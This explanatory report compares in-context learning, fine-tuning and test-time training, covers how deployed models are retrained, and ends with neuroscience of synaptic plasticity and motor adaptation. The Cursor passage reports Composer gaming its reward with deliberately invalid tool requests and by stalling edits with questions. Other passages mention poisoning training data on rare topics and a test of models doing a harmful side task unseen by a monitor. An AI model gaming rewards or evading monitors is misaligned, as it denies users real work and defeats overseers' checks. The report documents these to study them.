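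When the examples in the context strictly alternated between "Baz" and "Rud", the model ignored the numbers and gave every new pair the label that came next in the pattern. In-context learning thus applies habits from pretraining to a new task, even when they don't fit it. Confavreux and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea, discussed in the second section, that language models literally carry out gradient descent on their context.

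Fine-tuning has a different drawback. In the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, the activations for all the pairs collapsed into two opposite directions, one for each label. When the examples were in context instead, the activations still reflected the individual numbers. The collapse may help explain why fine-tuned knowledge is less flexible, since a model that represents (12, 80) and (30, 95) almost identically has less information for answering a question about their sums. The researchers did not test this directly, and their evidence linking the collapse to the model's errors is only correlational. The collapse was weaker with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

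### When more examples favour training

Earlier comparisons reached conflicting conclusions. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods using the same models and number of examples, and found that fine-tuned models could generalise well to unfamiliar kinds of data. *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024) found that models detected hidden patterns much better in context than through fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning used thousands of times more examples.

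Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, attribute much of the disagreement to unequal conditions. They note, for instance, that Yin and colleagues trained on the data only once. In their own study, 18 open models with up to 13 billion weights learned invented languages, whose "sentences" were meaningless strings of symbols produced by a grammar. A model's score is the chance that it gives a random valid string a higher probability than a random string with a single error, so guessing gives 0.5.

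After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in context, the most that all the models could fit, average scores ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 models to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral models. Most models also did better with fine-tuning than with in-context learning when given the same number of examples, and the gap grew with more examples. When the researchers changed the grammar one rule at a time, both methods did well only on the variant closest to the training language.

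The choice of symbols affected in-context learning much more than fine-tuning. In-context learning was at its worst when the researchers wrote the same grammar in tokens that had barely appeared in pretraining. This fits the earlier result that nonsense names made facts about celebrities harder to use in context. This sensitivity is a particular concern for non-human settings, where many symbols may be unfamiliar.

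Training works well when models must recognise more strings of the kind they have learned, as in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, but poorly when they must use facts in a new way, as in Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues' experiment. In a further experiment, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues taught models an invented operation on formulas that turns "sin" into "meep" and 35^x into x^35. In-context learning was usually better with only a few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning improved steadily. Training can also instil a general habit, as Singh and colleagues found when they trained a small model on changed environments.

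### Training a network on a single puzzle

Test-time training is the clearest example of what weight updates can do with very little data. Researchers have used it on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier ARC benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid.

Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, built a network called VARC that treats the grids as images. It has only 18 million weights and handles each new puzzle as follows:

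1. It starts from weights trained on 400 other puzzles and many generated examples.
2. A program makes variants of the new puzzle by rotating, flipping and recolouring its grids.
3. The network trains on the example pairs and their variants, which takes about 70 seconds on one graphics processor.
4. The network solves many versions of the test grid. The program reverses the changes and submits the two most common answers.

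The weights then return to their starting values for the next puzzle. VARC solved 54.5% of the puzzles, and a combination of several networks solved 60.4%, about the same as the average person. The same paper lists 44.0% for GPT-5 and 15.8% for DeepSeek R1. Large language models have since mostly solved this benchmark, so small networks no longer score competitively. Small networks remain useful for research because we know exactly what they were trained on.

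| System | Training before the test | Score | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC, 76,000 weights | None | 20% | About 20 minutes per puzzle |
| VARC, short test-time training | None | 26.1% | About 2 minutes per puzzle |
| VARC, long test-time training | None | 35.5% | About 30 minutes per puzzle |
| VARC, long test-time training | Variants of 400 puzzles | 40.0% | About 29 minutes per puzzle |
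| mvakde's transformer | None, but trains on all puzzles together | 44% | 67 cents in total |

The first row comes from ARC Prize. The three VARC rows come from *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026), which left out the generated examples. The last row comes from *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (mvakde).

A network with random weights learns nothing useful from context, so the rows without earlier training have no in-context counterpart. With test-time training, VARC went from random weights to solving more than a third of the puzzles. Weight updates can therefore build an ability from scratch, which an environment with new concepts might require.

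However, these networks benefited from their designers' knowledge of the puzzles. The designers knew that a puzzle usually still makes sense after its grids are rotated or recoloured, and they built the grids' two-dimensional layout into the networks. When mvakde removed this layout information, the transformer's score fell from 44% to 24%. In a truly alien environment, nobody would know which changes to a task left it valid.

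Training on other puzzles also helped. mvakde's transformer fell to about 20% when it trained on each puzzle separately from scratch. VARC did about ten points better when it trained on test puzzles one at a time than when it trained on them all at once, but it started from weights already trained on other puzzles. Hu and colleagues suspect that training on all the test puzzles at once made VARC forget some of what it had learned earlier.

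Longer test-time training improved the score in every comparison that Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck made, typically by about six points for VARC. But running VARC on all 400 puzzles took about 12 hours of processor time with short training and 191 with long training.

Language models can also combine the two routes by training on a puzzle's examples and then reading them in context. Akyürek and colleagues trained a small LoRA adapter for each puzzle and discarded it afterwards. *Test-Time Warmup for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) credits this method with a sixfold improvement on ARC. In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), fine-tuning on each test puzzle raised scores for language models of different sizes. An optimised version of that system scored 58% on ARC's private test, the highest score in 2024.

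### Comparing the routes

*Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024) points out that the compute needed to process a context grows with the square of its length, while the compute needed for fine-tuning grows in proportion to the data. Context therefore often takes less compute for a few examples, and fine-tuning often takes less for a large collection. External notes fall in between, because a system can store a lot and read back only what it needs.

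| | Context | Notes read back into context | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate | Immediate once the system finds the right note | About a minute or more per puzzle, even for a small network |
| Persistence | Until the context is cleared | Until someone deletes the note | Until further training overwrites it |
| Capacity | Limited to what fits in the context window | Very large, but only what fits in the window has any effect | Very large; the weights hold most of what a model knows |
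| Flexibility of use | High for familiar kinds of material, including reversals and other inferences | High if the model has learned to use retrieved text | High for more cases of the same kind, low for using a fact in a new way |
| Data needed | A few examples, if earlier training prepared the model | One useful record | Usually many examples, or many variants of a few |

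## How often are deployed models retrained, and why not continuously?

The large AI companies release new versions of their models every few weeks or months and keep the weights fixed in between, although weight updates persist and can build new skills. Cursor has a five-hour cycle, but it also makes its updates in batches.

### What "retraining" can mean

People use the word "retraining" for four different events, which differ greatly in cost.

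In a new pretraining run, developers start again from random weights and then repeat all the later stages. It is cheaper to continue training an existing pretrained model, called a base model, on more text, which can add newer facts or specialised knowledge. Cursor did this for its coding model Composer 2, starting from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Developers can also keep the base model and redo only the post-training, meaning the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn it into an assistant or agent. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2, and credits the improvement to more training, more complex reinforcement learning environments and new learning methods. In the smallest kind of retraining, the developer adjusts the weights of a model already in use and replaces it with the new version, often without changing the name.

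Some changes look like learning to a user but involve no training. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude's memory began to work across more of the company's products in August 2026, with a list of remembered topics that users can edit or delete. The memories are notes stored outside the model, and its weights stay the same.

### Releases and training cutoffs in 2026

A model's training cutoff is the date when its training data end. Anthropic also publishes a date up to which a model's knowledge is reliable, which can be earlier. The table lists the cutoff that Anthropic's pages give for each model, which is the training cutoff for some models and the reliable-knowledge date for others.

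| Model | Company | Date in 2026 | Cutoff (Anthropic only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | February 17 | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | April 16 | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | May 28 | January 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 9 | January 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July | |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Summer | May 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | September 1 | June 2026 |
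| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | September | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | September 28 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | October 7 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 9 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | |

Most of the Anthropic dates come from the company's release notes and model pages, including *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5*. The three earliest come from systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*. The cutoffs come from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, its *Models overview* and the model pages. For OpenAI and Google, the table gives the month in which ARC Prize listed each model as released or tested.

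Anthropic has released new models more often than it has moved their training cutoffs forward. Opus 4.8 followed Opus 4.7 after six weeks, and Fable 5.2 followed Fable 5.1 after ten. But Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all have a cutoff of January 2026, and the five Anthropic models released from September to November all have a cutoff of June. When Fable 5.2 came out, its newest training data were more than four months old.

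We can't tell from the table which of the four events led to each release. Models with the same cutoff may share a base, or the company may have pretrained several models of different sizes on the same data. A later cutoff doesn't prove there was a new pretraining run, because continued training of an old base can also add recent text. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) describes each of the company's recent models as pretrained and then post-trained, without naming a base. Different product names don't always mean different models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

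The interval between pretraining runs is partly a choice. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the weights first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By early September, Fortune (2026) had reported training pauses at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

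### Learning from users every few hours

Cursor comes closest to continuous retraining. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how it works in a post that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026:

1. Cursor gives users a checkpoint and collects billions of tokens from their interactions with it.
2. It turns the users' reactions into rewards.
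3. It uses the rewards to compute an update to all the weights.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse.

Speed matters because this kind of reinforcement learning works best on outputs from the weights it is updating. Updates based on outputs from a much older checkpoint would be less reliable.

Cursor measured the gains for Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on live users. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the company doesn't break them down by cycle. They also reflect what users in general want, so someone who explains an unusual codebase to the model in the morning shouldn't expect that evening's checkpoint to have learned it. However, Cursor is exploring versions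 for particular organisations.

Training on live reactions also gave the model new ways to exploit its reward. Cursor at first discarded any attempt in which the model made an invalid tool request, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded attempt could not earn a negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it was never penalised for code it hadn't written. The team noticed both problems and changed how it computed the rewards. If no one had been monitoring the training, each new checkpoint could have strengthened the habit of asking questions, which would have sharply reduced the number of edits.

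### Why new training damages old skills

Catastrophic forgetting happens because different tasks depend on the same weights. Two weights are enough to show this. Suppose a model predicts

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and has to learn two facts. Fact A is that the input (1, 1) should give 2, and fact B is that the input (1, 0) should give 3. Both weights start at 0.

| Training so far | w₁ | w₂ | Output for A (should be 2) | Output for B (should be 3) |
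|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, then B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| A and B in turn, many times | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Training on A moves both weights to 1, which gives the right answer for A. Training on B then changes only w₁, because x₂ is 0 in B's input. The model now gets B right, but its answer for A is 4, as far from the correct answer of 2 as it was before any training. The model could have fit both facts, as the last row shows, but it lost the first because training on B didn't count errors on A.

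We can calculate the damage. If a step of size η corrects an error e on B, the output for A changes by

η × e × (x_A · x_B).

In the example, η is 1, e is 2 and the dot product of the inputs is 1, so the output for A rises by 2. If the inputs had nothing in common, their dot product would be 0 and the output for A would not change. Tasks in a language model overlap in far more complicated ways, but every update still changes weights that other skills use.

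The last row also suggests a remedy called replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Brains appear to do something similar when they reactivate past experience during rest and sleep. For a language model, replay takes extra computing time, and the developer has to decide what to replay. A general model has so many skills that a small sample of old data will miss some of them.

Catastrophic forgetting doesn't always occur. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, first to look up claims in Wikipedia, then to predict the output of computer code, and finally to answer physics questions. By the end, the model still scored between 44% and 46% on the first task with every method they tried, including ordinary reinforcement learning. They cite earlier evidence that reinforcement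 learning on a model's own outputs tends to find solutions close to the original model, which may limit forgetting.

### Losing the ability to learn

The more serious problem in the same experiment was that the model almost stopped learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. With ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy on the coding task rose from 18.5% to a peak of only 21.1% in 200 steps. The researchers' own method reached 39.8% in the same number of steps, so the model was capable of learning the task.

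In a more direct test, Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then trained it further on a harder version of the Wikipedia task. Its accuracy fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step run. A model without the mathematics training learned the task. Training on physics first did less harm, and that model reached 19.9%.

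Part of the explanation may be that reinforcement learning compares each attempt with the average for that question, so the model learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails. The researchers' model made eight attempts per question. If each attempt had a 2.6% chance of success, at least one would succeed on about 19% of questions. If earlier training had narrowed the model's behaviour and cut that chance to 0.1%, the model could learn from fewer than 1% of questions.

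Two standard remedies for forgetting, replay and a penalty for moving away from the original model, did not help with this problem. In the three-task run, the model ended with 20.4% on the coding task after ordinary reinforcement learning, 19.1% with replay and 20.2% with the penalty. But the problem depends on the tasks. When the researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning to train the smaller Qwen3-4B on six simpler puzzles in a row, the model made progress on every one.

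### Bad data and shared weights

Most conversations make poor training material because they rarely include a correct answer, and a user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. Programmers give Cursor an unusually clear sign of approval when they keep the code it writes, but its reward signal is still so noisy that the company needs large batches to see any progress.

Some users would also try to corrupt the model. Suppose an update draws on a million conversations, of which 1,000 come from people promoting a worthless medicine. That is only 0.1% of the data, so it would hardly affect what the model has learned about common subjects. But if only 50 honest conversations mention the medicine, about 95% of the conversations about it come from its promoters. Such attacks work best on subjects with little data, which at first includes almost everything in a new environment.

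Permission also limits the supply of data. According to the Transparency Hub, the user data that may go into training Claude Sonnet 5.5 consists of feedback, bug reports and material that users have explicitly allowed the company to use.

Continuous training is also difficult because many users share one set of weights. Suppose two people play the lamp game from the first section, but their buttons are wired differently. If both games update the same weights, what the model learns from one game interferes with what it learns from the other. Learning in context avoids this conflict because each session has its own context. The company could give each user a separate model, but a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, so a million copies would take up 16 million gigabytes. The company would also lose much of the efficiency of running many users' requests through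 the same weights at once.

Small adapters such as LoRA reduce the storage problem because most of the weights stay shared. But someone still has to train each adapter, store it and check that it hasn't made the model worse.

### Each snapshot needs its own tests

A five-hour cycle leaves little time for the tests that large developers run before a release. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic examined about 4,100 simulated sessions for misleading behaviour and compared the model's answers within each of 1,350 pairs of political requests. For Claude Haiku 5.5, one test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions ran 54 scenarios 200 times each.

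Developers can't assume that an old model's scores will hold for a new one. Through Anthropic's API, Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% for even-handedness on political topics, compared with 86.2% for Sonnet 5, but it acknowledged opposing views slightly less often (41.4% compared with 45.7%). Models from the same family can differ even more. In one test, a model had to carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When the monitor couldn't see the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49%.

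But developers don't repeat every test from scratch. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 was below its higher risk thresholds partly because Opus 5.5, which is more capable on most tests, was also below them. It used only automated tests to assess Haiku 5.5's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. A developer could similarly argue that a small update doesn't change earlier conclusions, and Cursor's quick tests before each deployment rest on a similar idea. The argument gets weaker as updates accumulate, because many small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has fully tested.

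### Letting a prompt carry part of the lesson

If training damages a model by moving its weights too far, one solution is to store some of what it learns outside the weights. Tiwari and colleagues do this with fast-slow training, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The weights are the "slow" part, trained through reinforcement learning, and a set of written instructions in the context is the "fast" part.

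The method alternates between the two:

1. The model attempts a batch of problems with its current instructions.
2. A second language model, GPT-5.2, reads some of the failures and proposes small edits to the instructions.
3. The method keeps a varied set of four or eight successful versions.
4. The model trains for six steps of reinforcement learning with these instructions in its context, and the cycle starts again.

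For the Wikipedia task, the starting prompt asked for one search query that would find the missing articles. After training, the prompt had grown into a long list of warnings, such as to use an article's exact title and to include a band's name both with and without "(band)" after it.

Written feedback is especially useful when the model almost never succeeds and so earns almost no rewards. In one experiment, the model had to find a path through a network with 25 branches, only one of which led to the goal. With reinforcement learning alone, it made almost no progress for about 250 steps. With fast-slow training, it began to earn rewards after about 50 steps, because the feedback showed where each path had gone wrong.

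On the main tasks, the researchers fitted curves to the results to estimate the accuracy each method was approaching:

| Task | Reinforcement learning alone | Fast-slow training | Steps needed to match reinforcement learning's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output of code | 43.0% | 47.4% | A third as many |
| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% | About 70% as many |
| Harder Wikipedia task | 17.3% | 25.0% | A third as many |

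Fast-slow training also kept the weights closer to the original model. At the same accuracy, it gave a KL divergence up to 70% lower, meaning that the model's output probabilities differed less from the original's. This seems to have preserved the ability to learn. After fast-slow training on mathematics, the model could learn the harder Wikipedia task about as well as the original model could. In the three-task run, fast-slow training finished with 40.6% on the coding task, twice the score with ordinary reinforcement learning.

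Some of fast-slow training's advantage might come from GPT-5.2, which reinforcement learning alone did not use. To check this, the researchers used GPT-5.2 to improve the instructions once, froze them and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning. The results were about the same as without improved instructions (41.5% against 41.4% on the coding task), while fast-slow training reached 43.7%. So most of the advantage comes from revising the instructions as the weights change. When tasks changed during training, though, revising the instructions once at the start of each task was enough to recover most of the lost performance.

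Dividing the learning between the weights and the instructions leaves the model dependent on the instructions. On the coding task, the trained weights scored 43.1% with their instructions but only 25.1% without them, compared with 38.1% for weights from ordinary reinforcement learning. Each training step on this task also took about twice as long, but the method was still faster overall because it needed far fewer steps.

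Most of these results come from Qwen3-8B. A shorter test on the harder Wikipedia task used Qwen3-32B, with four times as many weights, and the best score rose from 21.0% to 22.3%. The advantage therefore persisted at the largest size tested, but the leading commercial models are probably much larger. The sequences also had at most six tasks, whereas a deployed model would have to keep learning for months.

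### Turning a document into weights

Fast-slow training still takes hundreds of steps. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) try to store a single document in a model's weights almost immediately.

Context distillation trains a model to answer without a document as it would have answered with the document in its context. A language model writes questions about the document, the original model answers them with the document in its context, and a copy is trained to give the same answers without it. Because the copy trains on answers to questions, this partly avoids the problem in the previous section, where models trained on a sentence could repeat it but not use it. But the process can take minutes for each document.

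Doc-to-LoRA trains a second network to predict the result of this process. The network, H, reads the document c and produces a LoRA adapter H(c) for the main model. Training makes the two sets of answers as similar as possible by minimising

KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_{θ+H(c)}(y | x) ),

where x is a question and y an answer. The left side has the document in its context, and the right side has only the adapter. Unlike the exact weight changes in the second section, which differ for every token, H(c) is a single change that approximates the document's effect for many questions at once.

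The researchers tested this mainly on Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, using an H with 309 million weights. On SQuAD, a standard test of reading comprehension, the model with the adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the text in its context. Producing the adapter took less than a second. On a sample of 100 questions, the method reached 86.6% of the in-context score, while ordinary context distillation reached 65.0% after more than ten minutes per document. Distillation would probably overtake it with hundreds or thousands of practice questions, but would take much longer.

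The method also worked on documents much longer than those H had trained on. In one test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in a long text. H had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, but the model found the number almost every time in texts of up to 40,000 tokens. Gemma's context window holds only 8,000 tokens. Reading a 128,000-token text in context took more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory, while the adapter took less than 50 megabytes.

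In another experiment, H produced adapters from the activations of a different model that can process images. Gemma 2 2B, which handles only text, then had to choose which of ten options was in a picture it had not received. It was correct 75% of the time, although H had not seen any images in training. The options were familiar things such as a church or a golf ball, so the adapter only had to convey which known concept applied.

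*SHINE*, another method presented at ICML 2026, also turns a context into an adapter in a single pass, but it does so by reusing the language model's own weights. An online demonstration on Hugging Face runs it on Qwen3-8B, which is about four times the size of Gemma 2 2B.

These methods solve the speed problem, and they avoid catastrophic forgetting because the original weights never change and a user can remove an adapter at any time. But they don't yet amount to continual learning. In Doc-to-LoRA's main experiments, the model receives one document and then answers questions about it. A system that learned from a new environment for months would have to combine many adapters or merge them into its main weights, and merging would bring back the risk of interference.

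The training target also limits what H can do. H learns to imitate a model that has the document in its context, so it can make what that model learned last longer, but nothing in its training pushes it to find what the model missed. If an environment requires a concept that the model cannot form from its context, the adapter won't supply it.

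## How does a brain adapt to an unfamiliar environment?

A brain keeps learning while it is in use. Its neurons, the cells that carry signals, connect at synapses, and the strength of these connections changes throughout life. Neuroscientists call a lasting change of this kind synaptic plasticity. The brain adapts through several processes that run at once at different speeds, so an animal in an unfamiliar place can act on what it saw a second ago while slower changes are just beginning.

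| Timescale | What changes | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Activity of neurons | A few items held in mind |
| A single experience | Synapses in the hippocampus | A memory of what happened where |
| Many attempts | Synapses that were active before a reward or an error | Skills and habits |
| A night to several years | Synapses in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer | General knowledge |

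### Holding information in activity

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Working memory, the ability to keep things in mind, has to hold information for much longer. When a monkey must remember for several seconds where a light flashed, some neurons in its prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, keep firing until the monkey can respond. Short-lived changes in synapses may also help. A person playing the lamp game could hold "red flips 1 and 2" in working memory and use it immediately. But working memory can hold only a few items, and an interruption can erase them. Longer-lasting memories require more durable changes in synapses.

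### Hebb's rule and the third factor

The best-known rule for changing a synapse comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. In its simplest form, the change in the strength w is

Δw = η × x × y,

where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is that of the receiving neuron and η is a learning rate. If w is 0.5, η is 0.1 and both neurons are fully active (x = y = 1), the strength rises to 0.6. If either neuron is silent, it stays at 0.5. As *Spike-Based Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Space* points out, the change depends only on these two neurons, and possibly on the present strength of the synapse, but not on any other neuron or signal.

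Hebb's rule therefore strengthens useful and useless connections alike. Its timescale is also too short for most behaviour. In traditional experiments, two neurons have to fire within tens of milliseconds of each other for their connection to strengthen, but someone who presses a button may wait seconds to find out whether it was the right one.

Three-factor rules address both problems. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, describe how joint activity sets a temporary flag at the synapse, called an eligibility trace. The strength changes only if a further signal arrives before the flag fades. This signal can mark reward, punishment, surprise or novelty, and chemicals such as dopamine may carry it to many synapses at once. A simplified version of the formula in *Meta-SpikePropamine* updates the trace E at each time step:

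E ← γE + xy.

The strength then changes by

Δw = η × M × E,

where M is the third factor and γ sets how quickly the trace fades.

Suppose γ is 0.8 per second, η is 0.1 and a button press leaves a trace of 1. If a reward (M = 1) comes three seconds later, the trace has faded to 0.8³, or 0.51, and the connection strengthens by about 0.05. After ten seconds, the trace has faded to 0.11 and the same reward adds only 0.01. The connection doesn't change if there is no signal, and it weakens after a disappointing result (M = −1).

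Because so many synapses receive the same signal, a reward also strengthens connections that happened to be active but didn't contribute to it. Repetition separates these from the connections that did. If ten of 20 presses succeed and feedback always comes after three seconds, a synapse that was active only before the successes gains 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. One that was active before five successes and five failures has no net change. Learning from reward is therefore slow when many synapses are active and each attempt produces only one feedback signal.

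### Learning a place in a single pass

Some synapses change after one experience. The clearest case is in the hippocampus, deep in each side of the brain, where "place cells" fire when an animal is in a particular spot. *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* describes experiments in which researchers injected current into one neuron while a mouse ran on a treadmill. The current produced a plateau potential, a strong electrical state that lasts far longer than a spike. After a single plateau, the neuron became a place cell that fired near where the mouse had been within a few seconds of the plateau. A second plateau at a nearby location moved the cell's preferred place there. If the second location was far enough away, the cell kept its old place and gained another.

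This is behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity. It also occurs without injected current. Place cells can appear spontaneously as a mouse explores, and *Rapid memory encoding in a recurrent network model* reports that their emergence depends on natural plateaus. *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* (Cone and Shouval, 2021) models the process with separate traces for strengthening and weakening a synapse. These traces persist for seconds, and the plateau converts them into lasting changes.

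A mouse running at 20 centimetres per second covers 40 centimetres of track in the longer window of two seconds, but only four millimetres in a Hebbian window of 20 milliseconds. Millisecond timing still matters elsewhere in the hippocampus, and *Wired together, change together* suggests that different kinds of connection may follow different rules.

In this kind of one-trial learning, the synapses that change carry signals from other place cells, so the neuron relies on an existing code for space to gain a new preferred location. The experiments don't show that a single event can create such a code.

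### Why a brain might need two stores

A synapse that changes easily can also lose the information it stores, which is the problem of catastrophic forgetting from the previous section. A brain could avoid this by using a separate set of neurons for each experience, but then it could not generalise, because what it learned about one bird would not affect what it expected of another.

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain has two complementary learning systems. In their theory, the hippocampus stores each experience quickly, in patterns that overlap little. The neocortex learns slowly, in patterns that overlap a great deal, and so picks up what many experiences have in common. To show why the neocortex cannot learn faster, they taught an artificial network about penguins, which are birds that swim but cannot fly. The network lost some of what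 it knew about other animals when they trained it only on penguins, but kept that knowledge and learned about penguins more slowly when they mixed the new facts with the old ones.

The same problem arises with vocabulary. People can learn some aspects of a new word quickly, but the speech-recognition network described in *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* could not do so without overwriting other words. People must therefore have some other way to store a new word at first.

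In the theory, the hippocampus later supplies the mixture of old and new by replaying experiences to the neocortex. Recordings from animals support this. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* summarises findings that sequences of place-cell activity recur at higher speed during rest and sleep, within brief bursts called sharp waves and ripples. *A complementary learning systems model of how sleep moderates retrieval practice effects* adds that recalling something while awake could serve the same purpose. The gradual transfer of memories, called consolidation, may begin overnight and continue for much longer.

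### Evidence for and against the two stores

Much of the evidence for two learning systems with different speeds comes from damage to the hippocampus. *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* lists several tasks in which the hippocampus is important for learning from one trial, including one where an animal learns to fear a place after a short exposure. The review also describes graded amnesia, seen in several species, in which hippocampal damage affects recent memories more than old ones, as would be expected if the old ones had already moved to the neocortex. However, the review rejects the two-system view, arguing that other evidence contradicts it.

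People can learn general structure within minutes, even though this kind of learning is supposed to depend on the slow system. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* discusses a proposal that, within the hippocampus itself, one part keeps experiences separate and another combines them.

The neocortex sometimes learns quickly. *Decoding the Formation of New Semantics* cites experiments in which rats consolidated new information rapidly when it fitted a schema, a body of related knowledge they already had. It also reports that some patients with damage around the hippocampus learned new associations through "fast mapping", in which people infer what an unfamiliar word refers to. Other researchers dispute this finding.

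In 2016, Dharshan Kumaran, Demis Hassabis and McClelland revised the theory. In their version, the neocortex can learn fast when new information is consistent with what it has already learned, the hippocampus can generalise to some extent, and replay can favour experiences that matter for the animal's goals instead of repeating experiences in proportion to how often they occurred. The revised theory fits the evidence better, but fast neocortical learning offers little help in a radically new environment, where few observations fit an existing schema.

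### Reaching against an invented force

Researchers can watch adaptation trial by trial if they change the physics of a simple movement. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994), in *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task*, had eight people hold the handle of a robot arm and move it ten centimetres to a target. The robot pushed on the hand with a force that depended on its velocity v:

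f = Bv, where B = [−10.1, −11.2; −11.2, 11.1] newton-seconds per metre.

When the hand moved along the first axis at 0.4 metres per second, the robot resisted with 4.0 newtons and pushed sideways with 4.5. The robot exerted no force when the hand was still, so people couldn't detect the field before they moved.

At first the force bent their paths into hooks. Over 1,000 reaches the paths became nearly straight again, although nobody had asked participants to move in straight lines. Most of the improvement came early. By the end, many participants said they no longer felt the force. When the robot switched it off without warning, their hands veered the opposite way, roughly mirroring their first errors. These aftereffects indicate that people had learned to predict the force and cancel it, not just to stiffen their arms.

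The learning also transferred to places where people had never felt the force. Those who had practised on their right side showed aftereffects on their left, so they had learned more than a force for each position. Their expectations carried over in terms of joint angles and muscles, rather than as the general law a physicist would write, so the structure of the body shaped how they generalised.

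Even this short-term learning runs at two speeds. Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, modelled the compensation for a force as the sum of a fast and a slow process. After each trial, each process is updated by

x ← Ax + Be,

where e is the latest error, A is the share that the process retains and B is the share of the error that it learns. They fitted the model to data from 14 people:

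| Process | Retained from one trial to the next (A) | Learned from each error (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 59% | 21% |
| Slow | 99.2% | 2% |

The model predicts that a learned adaptation can return after it seems to have disappeared. Participants practised in one force field for about 130 trials and then in the opposite field for 15, which brought their compensation back to zero or slightly below. The robot then guided the hand along a straight channel, so there was almost no error to learn from. Within 10 to 20 trials, participants again pushed against the first field, and the effect then slowly faded.

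For example, the slow process might be at +0.2 and the fast one at −0.2, for a total of zero. After five trials without errors, the slow process is still at 0.19 but the fast one has shrunk to −0.01, so the total is back up to 0.18. So behaviour can look fully unlearned while two memories remain and cancel each other out.

The slow process here takes minutes, so these two processes are not the two stores that McClelland and colleagues describe. This kind of adaptation relies on the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Smith and colleagues allow that both processes might occur within single neurons or synapses.

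Unpredictable forces make adaptation much harder. In *Applied Motor Noise Affects Specific Learning Mechanisms during Short-Term Adaptation*, a measure of overall adaptation fell from about 0.7 to 0.2 when researchers added strong random disturbances. The fast learning process weakened most, while the slow one changed little.

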